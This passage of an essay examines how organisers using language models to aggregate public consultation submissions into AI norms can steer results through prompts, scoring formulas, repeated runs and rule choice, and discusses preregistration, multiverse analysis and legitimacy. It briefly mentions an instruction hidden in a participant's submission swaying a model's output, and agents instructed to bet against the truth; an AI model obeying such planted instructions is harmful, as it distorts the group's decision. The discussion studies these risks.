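They think many researchers run only one analysis but let the data guide their choice of it. When critics object, these researchers believe they are being accused of running many analyses and hiding most of them, and they truthfully reply that they ran only one. But the result is still unreliable, because a standard significance test assumes that the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

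The same can happen to an organiser, who might merge three identical letters asking for refusals because they look like a campaign. If the letters had asked for cautions, the same organiser might have seen sincere agreement and counted all three. The organiser makes only one decision about merging, and it seems to follow from the material. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, makes the point in its title, since filtering and merging are both data processing.

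The same problem can arise when the process is automated. OpenAI amended its Model Spec with an automated loop that kept changes if they brought a model's rankings closer to participants' rankings. A change can pass that test by matching chance features of those rankings. Testing the changes it kept on rankings the loop had never used would show whether this had happened.

### How much results move

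When Du gave three models the same two-person profiles twice, some of the models' recommendations changed. Du also presented the same ratings as being for restaurants or travel options. The table shows how often the recommendation changed in each case.

| What changed in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Options became restaurants | 15.2% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
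| Options became travel | 14.8% | 24.0% | 14.4% |

The first row shows how often each model's choices changed by chance, with the prompt unchanged. When the options became restaurants, GPT's and Qwen's choices changed seven to eight percentage points more often than in that row, while Claude's changed about as often. Claude's rise of 3.6 points with travel is small enough to be due to chance.

These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show that one presentation favours a particular rule. But an organiser who wants a certain result can also exploit random changes by rerunning the prompt. Suppose two runs differ 20.4% of the time, as Claude's did, and the model only ever picks one of two options. If all profiles are equally unstable, it picks the less common option in about 11.5% of runs (2 × 0.115 × 0.885 = 0.204). Ten runs would then produce both options for 71% of profiles.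 If instead the model picks each option half the time for 41% of profiles and never changes its choice for the rest, ten runs would produce both options for only 41%.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, using five to seven prompts for each. In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions with those drawn from human labels.

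For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models reduced the 94.4% to 69.7% and the 98.1% to 68.1%.

Those figures describe the most misleading of at least 90 combinations, so high values are expected. Someone with no wish to mislead runs a lower but still large risk. A combination picked at random led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest.

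All 18 models are old by current standards, and newer ones probably mislabel fewer texts. But on one task, a configuration that scored 96% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold for statistical significance. When the human labels gave a result just short of it, the models' labels gave a significant result close to 70% of the time.

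An organiser has much more room to steer the result when a group splits 51 to 49 than when it splits 80 to 20, at least when there are only two positions to count. In the closer split, a few misread submissions can reverse the majority.

Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation their statistical analysis could account for. But the analysis only compared detailed prompts with brief ones, and prompts that included examples with prompts that didn't. Two equally detailed prompts could still lead to opposite conclusions on a particular question.

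### The fourth root

A scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of model. CoVal, OpenAI's collection of public criteria for judging chatbot answers, includes a version that keeps all the usable criteria. In that version, each criterion that an answer meets adds the following to its score:

*contribution = average rating × (number of raters)<sup>1/4</sup>*

Hitzig and colleagues included the fourth root of the number of raters so that criteria with more raters would count for more, with diminishing returns. If one person rates a criterion 8, it contributes 8 × 1 = 8. If sixteen people give another an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Plain averaging would put the first criterion ahead, while adding up the ratings would put the second far ahead.

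| Formula | One person rates it 8 | Sixteen people rate it 5 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 8 | 5 |
| Average × fourth root of raters | 8 | 10 |
| Average × square root of raters | 8 | 20 |
| Sum of ratings | 8 | 80 |

The fourth root is the number of raters raised to the power of 0.25. Any power above about 0.17 puts the sixteen people's criterion first, and no one can tell from the ratings alone which power is right.

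The formula especially affects criteria that participants added. Only the participant who added such a criterion rated it, so it can contribute at most 10. A criterion that OpenAI supplied can contribute as much with sixteen raters and an average of 5. Discounting a single rating is reasonable, because nobody knows whether other people would agree with it. But some of the participants' criteria might have been popular if others had seen them.

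The formula also makes merging duplicates more important. Suppose four people separately write the same criterion and each rates it 8. The criterion contributes 32 in total if it is kept as four entries, but only 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, if it is merged into one entry with four raters. An organiser who merges duplicates for tidiness would remove almost two thirds of the criterion's weight.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge there is no single correct way to combine the ratings, and suggest reporting results under different weightings when people disagree. In their follow-up study, people preferred the answer with the higher score just over 60% of the time. When two scores were close, the higher one predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. Combining the ratings differently could therefore reverse a close ranking without making it clearly more or less accurate.

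### Trying configurations until one suits

Suppose an organiser wants the assistant to refuse questions about doses, and each configuration has a 20% chance of producing a statement that recommends refusal. With ten independent configurations, the chance that at least one produces such a statement is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. The organiser can publish that statement with an accurate description of the model and prompt, without mentioning the other nine configurations. Baumann and colleagues warn that it is almost impossible to distinguish manipulated analyses from legitimate ones afterwards.

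Real configurations aren't independent, however, because they all process the same submissions, and different models learn from much of the same text, often with similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

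Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75<sup>20</sup>). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. An organiser who tries 20 models may likewise find that none of them produces certain results.

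Several runs of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

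*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can also make the same errors because some questions are hard for all of them. How excessive their agreement looks depends on which models and questions researchers compare and how much agreement they expect. The cause of the shared errors hardly matters, though, to an organiser looking for a favourable result.

Correlation between configurations can make the 89% much lower. Suppose that on 30% of questions each configuration has a two-in-three chance of favouring the organiser, and that on the other 70% none does. One configuration still succeeds 20% of the time overall, but trying ten raises the chance only to 30%.

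The labelling study fits this pattern. Each of the seven best models produced false differences in 26% to 30% of the cases where the human labels showed none. If the errors had been independent, at least one of the 35 or more combinations of those models and prompts would nearly always have produced a false difference. At least one did so in 69.7% of these cases, which suggests that the errors were concentrated on certain hypotheses.

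But an organiser can also choose a configuration deliberately. In the prediction-market experiment, the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, and those agents' errors correlated negatively with the honest agents' errors (−0.33). An organiser could similarly tell a model to "give particular weight to safety", which would probably favour refusals. Such an instruction is more reliable than picking a configuration at random, but anyone who reads the prompt can object to it.

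### Choosing the rule after seeing the ballots

In the medicine example, an organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the ballots can be sure of getting any of the three norms. Plurality picks full answers, the Borda count picks cautions and instant runoff picks refusals. Each rule is well known, and the organiser can give a respectable argument for using it. An organiser who also controls a series of majority votes may have even more power to steer the result, as McKelvey's theorem implies.

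Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest using a formal procedure for this choice too. A "rule picking rule" takes the ballots and a list of acceptable rules, and selects one of the rules. One of their examples, which an organiser should avoid, selects whichever rule ranks a particular option highest. Even if every rule on the list is neutral, this procedure favours that option. An organiser who privately wants refusals and then argues for instant runoff is following the same procedure without announcing it.

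Their own proposal, Aggregation by Consistency, works as follows:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule on the list to both groups and count how many pairs of options the two results put in different orders.
3. Repeat this with many random splits and select the rule with the least disagreement on average.

Suppose five people rank the medicine norms A, B, C, five rank them A, C, B and five rank them B, C, A. The list contains plurality and "veto", which ranks options by how few people put them last. Under plurality, A has ten first choices, B has five and C has none, so C comes last in both groups in almost every split. Under veto, each norm has five last places. If more people put A last than B in one group, more people put B last than A in the other, and the same holds for every pair, so the groups can never agree on a clear order for any of them. By Berker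 and colleagues' formulas, the groups disagree on average on at most about 1.03 of the three pairs under plurality and at least 1.5 under veto, counting a tie as half, so the procedure selects plurality.

This choice depends on the ballots, but the organiser has no discretion over it after fixing the procedure and the list. The list can still tilt the result. The organiser must also accept consistency as the goal, although a consistent rule isn't necessarily fair. A rule that always chose refusals would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues allow only rules that meet basic conditions such as anonymity and neutrality.

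The procedure may also switch to a rule that ranks an option lower after some voters move that option up their ballots. Berker and colleagues prove that this problem affects every anonymous rule-picking rule that treats reversed ballots symmetrically, for example by swapping plurality for veto when every voter reverses their ranking. Such failures were typically rare in their experiments.

They also tested the procedure on 25 US local elections that had used instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both groups in every split they tried, but it wasn't the same rule in every election. In some elections, instant runoff was the least consistent rule. An organiser who adopts such a procedure should therefore expect the rule to change from one consultation to the next, which participants may find hard to accept.

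### Framing the question

An organiser can also steer the result through the wording of the question. "How should the assistant make sure adults get accurate information about their medicines?" will probably attract different submissions from "How should the assistant prevent overdoses?", though both concern the same three norms. Even a perfect aggregation of the answers can't undo that effect.

The choice of examples can also affect the result. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected for its collective alignment study shaped the feedback. It adds that participants judged behaviours in isolation, so they could, for example, approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Hitzig and colleagues note that the criteria supplied in advance may have influenced participants' responses.

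An organiser can measure the effect of wording by randomly giving half the participants one version of the question and half another. If the two halves produce different norms, the wording influenced the result. But each version then gets only half the submissions, and the organiser still has to decide what to do if the results differ.

### Fixing the configuration in advance

The most direct protection is to publish the whole configuration before the first submission arrives, including the criteria for filtering and merging, the number of runs and the method for choosing a draft. Researchers call this preregistration. Gelman and Loken describe a study that shows why it helps. The researchers had found a strong link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment with new participants and a fixed method. They had calculated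 a 99% chance of finding the link again, based on the first result, but it did not reappear.

An organiser who fixes the configuration in advance can't respond to surprises, such as campaign letters they didn't expect and have no policy for. Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration would work for most of their own projects, because they learned so much from looking at the data. One compromise is to develop the configuration on a random tenth of the submissions, publish it, and then apply it to the rest. The trial submissions would still need to count, perhaps by being included in the final run.

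Preregistration also can't prevent a biased choice made in advance. An organiser may already know from earlier consultations which model tends to favour caution. The provider may also update or withdraw the chosen model before the final run.

### Publishing every run

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every model, version, prompt and setting they tested, and how they chose between them. If an organiser does this, anyone can see that the published statement was the only one of ten to recommend refusals. Outsiders can also rerun the prompts if they have the submissions. Sharing the submissions may conflict with privacy, because people who write about medicine doses may mention their own or their children's illnesses. Removing such details takes work and can also remove the reasons for someone's view.

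The main limitation is that nobody can see runs the organiser left out. An independent body could do the final runs itself, using a configuration and number of runs agreed with the organiser in advance. The organiser could still rehearse privately on similar submissions, but would have less control over the official result.

### Comparing many configurations

An organiser can report the results of many configurations instead of defending one. Baumann and colleagues recommend testing several models and prompts and publishing the full range of results, an approach known as multiverse analysis. Suppose the recommendation is cautions in 70 of 100 configurations, refusals in 20 and full answers in 10. Participants would then know that the recommendation of cautions didn't depend on a single prompt, but also that other reasonable settings produced different recommendations.

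Generating 100 statements may cost little, but somebody has to compare them. A model could do this, though Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted errors they would have made too. Because models' errors are correlated, agreement between 100 configurations is also much weaker evidence than agreement between 100 independent experts.

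The group still needs one norm. If the organiser publishes the norm that the most configurations select, this amounts to a plurality vote among configurations the organiser has chosen. Adding 50 paraphrases of a prompt that favours refusals could change which norm wins, so the organiser would have to fix the set of configurations in advance as well.

People can provide a check that doesn't share the models' errors. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction. An organiser could have people classify the views in 100 randomly chosen submissions. That sample would estimate a 60% majority to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to catch a large distortion but not to settle a close result.

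### Testing with conflict profiles

Before using a configuration on a real group, an organiser can also test it on conflict profiles like Du's, where known rules produce different winners. If the model chooses the additive winner in half of 250 profiles, the estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The organiser could publish the estimate so that participants know roughly how the model tends to treat conflict.

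Such a test takes little work when the profiles consist of numbers, but more when people write paragraphs, because someone has to write realistic submissions for each invented group and make sure they express the intended preferences.

The result may not apply to the real consultation either. GPT's choices shifted when Du switched from random ratings to film ratings, and Du advises treating such figures as descriptions of a model's behaviour under particular conditions, not as its fixed policy. A useful test would have to use the same model version, prompt and kind of submission as the consultation.

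### Letting participants choose the rule

An organiser can also let the participants choose the rule, as the models did when Du's users kept that decision for themselves. Du calls this "structured deferral". It prevents the organiser or the model from quietly choosing the rule, but a larger group may find the rule as hard to agree on as the norm.

The medicine example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the fifteen people know which norm each rule would produce, and rank the rules accordingly. The six who want full answers prefer plurality, then the Borda count, then instant runoff. The five who want refusals have the opposite order. The four who want cautions prefer the Borda count, then instant runoff, then plurality. These are the original ballots with each norm replaced by the rule that produces it, so the group will choose whichever of the three rules it votes with and be no closer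 to a decision.

Real voters also tend to prefer the rules that help their favourite candidate, according to studies that Berker and colleagues cite. Participants should therefore choose the rule before they see the ballots, when they can't be sure whom it will help, though some may still guess correctly. They will need time to learn what the rules do. Someone also has to decide how to count the votes on which rule to use, though this matters less if most people favour the same one.

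### Writing the rule as code

An explicit rule written as code gives an organiser the least room to steer the result at the counting stage, because anyone can run it on the same ballots and get the same result. A language model can help design such a rule. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used GPT-4o mini to write rules for elections in which residents decide which local projects to fund. Their system prompted the model for several rules, scored them on past elections, kept the best and prompted it for variations on those.

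One of the resulting rules gives each project this score:

*score = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget)*

The city then funds projects in order of their scores, skipping any it can no longer afford. Suppose a park has 64% approval and costs half the budget, while new benches have 36% approval and cost a tenth of it. The park scores 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 and the benches score 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55, so the city funds the benches first. A resident who thinks this gives cost too much weight can point to the exact part of the formula responsible.

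Reading the code can also show that a description is wrong. The model described this rule as a geometric mean of approval and a cost term, which would take the square root of both. The code takes the square root of approval only. A geometric mean would have put the park first, by 0.65 to 0.57. If the city had published only the description, residents would have misunderstood how it ranked their projects.

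The model-written rules performed reasonably well. Thach and colleagues collected 617 real elections and tested the rules on those not used in the design. The table shows results for larger elections. Satisfaction measures how much money went to projects a voter approved of. The fairness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how fully groups with shared preferences received what their size entitled them to.

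| Rule | Total satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the most popular projects first | 97% | 0.69 |
| Model-written rules | 81% | 0.90 |
| A version of equal shares that spends leftover money | 80% | 0.93 |

The gain in satisfaction over equal shares was small, and fairness was slightly lower. These rules also can't be applied directly to AI norms, which have no prices.

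Participants can read the code without learning why the organiser chose that rule over the alternatives. Thach and colleagues' system rewarded rules for total satisfaction and subtracted a penalty for every election where the fairness score fell below a threshold. A higher threshold or another definition of fairness could have led the search to a different rule. An organiser could also run the search several times (the example above came from one of three runs) and keep the rule that gave the preferred result. To prevent this, the organiser would have to publish the threshold, the definition of fairness and the number of runs before the search began.

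## Does it matter that nobody can state the rule?

Even if an organiser publishes the model, the prompt and every run, participants may be unable to tell how the model weighed one person's objection against another's. This matters because different rules can produce different results, and the common rules correspond roughly to rival views about what people owe each other.

### Moral theories behind the rules

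The additive rule resembles utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total welfare of everyone affected. The least-misery rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that social inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. It also partly resembles T. M. Scanlon's view that a moral principle must be one nobody could reasonably reject, which gives more weight to the strongest individual complaint than to the number of people who gain. The Nash product lies between the two rules, because it favours ratings that are both high and equal.

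In Du's two-person example, the first person rates option 3 at 1 and the second rates it at 9, while both rate option 4 at 4. Moving from option 4 to option 3 lowers the first person's rating by three points and raises the second person's by five.

| Rule | Comparison that decides the matter | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A gain of 5 points against a loss of 3 | Option 3 |
| Nash product | One rating multiplied by 2.25 against another divided by 4 | Option 4 |
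| Least misery | A lowest rating of 1 against a lowest rating of 4 | Option 4 |

Two people could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about which option is right. One might think a large benefit to one person can justify a smaller loss to someone who ends up much less satisfied, and the other might not.

Adding more conditions for a fair rule doesn't necessarily settle that dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. It assumes that we can compare both levels of welfare and gains in welfare between people. A rule must then rank the options for every possible profile, respect unanimous preferences, treat all people alike and meet several other conditions. One of these prevents the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen from always getting their way. Only two kinds of rule meet all the conditions.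 They are the utilitarian sum, perhaps with a different way of breaking ties, and leximin, a version of least misery that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

People who accept all these conditions therefore still have to choose between the two moral views. An organiser who leaves the rule to a model also leaves it part of that choice, even if the consultation was meant to let participants decide. This matters in practice only when the rules give different results, and Bakker and colleagues found no reliable effect of changing the formula.

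### Where the likenesses break down

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known mathematical argument for adding, which Mongin (1994) examines in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory, and so do those of an impartial observer who judges for the group. Suppose also that the observer respects unanimous preferences. The observer's utility must then have this form:

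*W = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub> + b*

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s utility, and *b* and the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* are constants.

The weights need not be equal, so this is not utilitarianism. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls these rules "weighted utilitarian". They include a formula that counts a pharmacist's utility five times as much as anyone else's.

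The economist Amartya Sen and others also reject the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. One difficulty is that the utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone gives their favourite norm a utility of 1, their least favourite 0 and cautions 0.6. This means they would be equally happy with a guarantee of cautions or a 60% chance of their favourite and a 40% chance of their least favourite. The 0.6 may partly reflect a dislike of risk, so it doesn't necessarily measure how well off they would be.

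Ratings on a consultation form are an even poorer measure of welfare. A participant with no personal stake may rate refusals at 9 out of concern for other people's children. The additive rule also counts only the people who submitted ratings, whereas utilitarians would count everyone the norm affects, including patients who never took part.

The comparison with Rawls has a similar weakness. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls was concerned with "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, rather than welfare. Suppose a patient who can't afford a doctor rates full answers at 9 and refusals at 4, while a well-paid pharmacist rates full answers at 1 and refusals at 8. The least-misery rule picks refusals, which protects the pharmacist, although the patient is worse off in Rawls's sense.

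Scanlon's view can even favor a different option from least misery. The strength of a complaint depends partly on how much a person loses compared with the alternatives, not only on how low their rating is. In Du's example, the second person loses five points under option 4, and the first loses three under option 3. If points were all that mattered, the stronger complaint would be against option 4, the least-misery winner. But Scanlon cares about people's reasons for objecting, which no formula for combining ratings includes. A model that reads their paragraphs can at least use those reasons.

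### Why the losing side needs to know the rule

Lazar and Manuali assess language models against six values that democratic procedures serve. They think an opaque rule especially damages one of them, conciliation, which means helping people with conflicting interests live together under shared decisions. Someone who watches a majority vote and loses has a strong but not decisive reason to accept the result, and a weaker one if they always lose. When a language model produces the result, the organiser can't show the losing side how everyone's views led to it, or guarantee that it wasn't affected by the model's bias or an instruction hidden in somebody's submission. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models are "simply the wrong kind of tool" for reconciling competing interests and values, and would rather use them to help citizens find and understand information.

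In the medicine example, suppose instant runoff chose refusals. The four people who most wanted cautions can object that the rule eliminated cautions even though that norm beats each of the others head to head. They can also ask for a recount, which could change the result if it found a mistake. Now suppose a model wrote a statement recommending refusals instead. The four can complain that it misreports their views, but they can't object to a rule they don't know. Running the model again wouldn't settle an appeal either, because if the two statements differed, nothing would make one of them the correct result.

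In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) bases a similar argument on a "publicity requirement", under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that people with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar argues that the powerful can meet this requirement only if they can explain their decisions, including the computational tools they use to support them.

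Explanations matter particularly for a collective statement, because the organiser presents it as the group's own view. Readers can judge an expert's reasons for recommending cautions, but an organiser's claim that the public agreed on cautions depends on how that agreement came about. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which concerns the selection of arguments to show people in deliberative polls, argues that if a civic process can't give people a checkable answer to "why was I shown this?", they have to trust whoever runs it.

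*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" and distinguishes two sources. Companies may keep prompts, data and model internals secret, which they could fix by publishing them. The calculations may also be too complex for people to understand even if published. Under the paper's standard, the people affected by a decision should be able to connect it to the relevant facts and rules, but not every output has to be "mechanically dissectible".

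*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only through its consequences, such as violations of the public's rights, and argues that standards for human government apply less forcefully to algorithms. Even if that is true of a model, the organiser is still a person or an institution with obligations to participants. But the objection does help identify when opacity is harmful. It may violate nobody's rights when a summary only gives officials ideas, but when a decision binds people, it can deprive them of a fair chance to challenge that decision.

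The answer also depends on the stakes. Lazar and Manuali accept that democratic values such as equality are less important for a chatbot's conversational norms than for a state's use of force, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. That seems right for a norm about emojis, but a norm that determines whether people can find out a safe dose has more serious consequences.

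People may also accept losing for reasons unrelated to the rule. *AI and Collective Decisions* reports a randomised experiment with 181 people, who all encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some used a display that let them hear other people describe the experiences behind their views. This increased their trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate to them. However, the final screen also reported a majority vote, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept an unknown rule. Participants may also see a process as legitimate when it isn't.

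### Is agreement the right goal?

Critics of the Habermas Machine raise an objection that publishing a rule wouldn't answer. Palomo Hernández argues that its design makes agreement necessary, because the process can't end with the conclusion that people's positions are irreconcilable. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people who argue must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that any result must remain open to challenge. Participants also work in private and never argue with each other.

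Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly complains in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the system treats people as "isolated information processors". Sætra doubts that a process without human interaction counts as deliberation, and warns that participants may examine a statement less critically if they think the machine is neutral.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Palomo Hernández calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian, but that description fits the 2022 forerunner, which averaged predicted ratings, better than the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. In Tessler and colleagues' surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But Sætra points out that the study didn't measure whether people came to respect or trust those they disagreed with, which is one aim of deliberation.

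The criticism of agreement as a goal applies to any prompt that asks a model for common ground, because it discourages the model from answering that there isn't any. An accurate statement for the medicine group might be that everyone wants to prevent overdoses but they disagree about whether refusing to answer would help. An organiser could explicitly allow the model to report such a disagreement, then settle it with an ordinary vote.

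### Don't human chairs do the same?

Committee chairs and facilitators also combine views without a formula. In a Quaker business meeting, for example, a clerk judges the "sense of the meeting" and records it as a minute, without a vote. If people accept this from a clerk, a defender of language models can reasonably ask why a model should meet a stricter standard.

Lazar and Manuali agree that human summarisers have many biases. But they argue that people can hold a human accountable for mistakes, and that different people's biases tend to cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias in many more cases. Suppose 100 clerks each bias the result of one consultation by one point, in a random direction. The average bias would typically be about a tenth of a point. If one model with the same one-point bias every time handled all 100, the average would still be a full point. This cancelling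 out does not help people in a single meeting with a biased chair, however.

Their point about accountability is weaker, because an organiser can answer for a model's statement much as an employer answers for a clerk's minute. A more important difference is that a Quaker clerk writes the minute for people in the room, who can object before the meeting accepts it, ask the clerk for reasons, and eventually appoint somebody else. An unstated rule may do little harm under those conditions. When a government consultation uses a model to summarise thousands of submissions for officials, participants may have none of these protections.

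### Can participants ratify the result?

Participants can also vote on the finished text, much as legislatures vote on bills that unelected staff have drafted. Nobody needs to know how the staff weighed different views, because the bill's authority comes from a vote with a known rule.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that approval after the fact is enough. In the abortion study by Fish and colleagues, 16% of participants rated their statement below the top two levels. Lazar and Manuali infer that these participants saw a significant divergence, but a rating just below the top two could still be favourable. Their stronger point is that participants might have endorsed a different slate even more.

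This becomes a serious problem when a model writes the only proposal on the ballot. Suppose the assistant currently fully answers questions about doses, and the original fifteen people vote on whether to replace that norm with the model's proposal.

| Model's proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with cautions | 9 | 6 |
| Refuse | 9 | 6 |

The group would ratify whichever of the two norms the model proposed, with the same nine people in favour either way, although ten of the fifteen prefer cautions to refusals.

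If the assistant already answers with cautions, the ratification vote gives much better protection. A proposal to answer fully would lose nine to six, and a proposal to refuse would lose ten to five. The vote can therefore block any proposal that a majority considers worse than the existing norm. It protects people less when rejecting a proposal would leave them with no norm, because they may then accept a poor one.

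After such a vote, an organiser can truthfully report that nine of fifteen people preferred refusals to the old norm, but not that the group wants refusals. To support the second claim, the ballot would need rival proposals, including some that participants wrote, and a stated rule for choosing between them.

### Can testing replace a stated rule?

Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, which gives it one clear advantage over a chair. Du collected 18,000 responses from three models in the main experiments. No chair could make that many decisions, or judge the same case repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. Tests on this scale can reveal the kind of tendencies that colleagues could only guess at in a chair.

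But the tendencies Du found shifted with the ratings and the prompt, and even a stable tendency wouldn't give the losing side a reason to accept a particular result. Suppose participants learn that a model chooses the additive winner 58% of the time. They might accept a lottery with those odds if they had agreed to it beforehand, but they didn't, and the figure doesn't explain why the model chose as it did in their case.

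An organiser could look for an explanation by changing some submissions and running the model again. This might show, for example, that the statement would usually have recommended cautions if two more people had asked for them. *Beyond transparency* argues that such counterfactual explanations, like published technical details, can leave the public dependent on experts. Any participant can check a Borda count by hand, but most would have to trust whoever ran the tests on a model. Testing would therefore come closest to meeting Lazar's publicity requirement if participants had good reason for that trust, for instance because they had chosen the testers or because groups on opposing sides had repeated the tests and got the same results.
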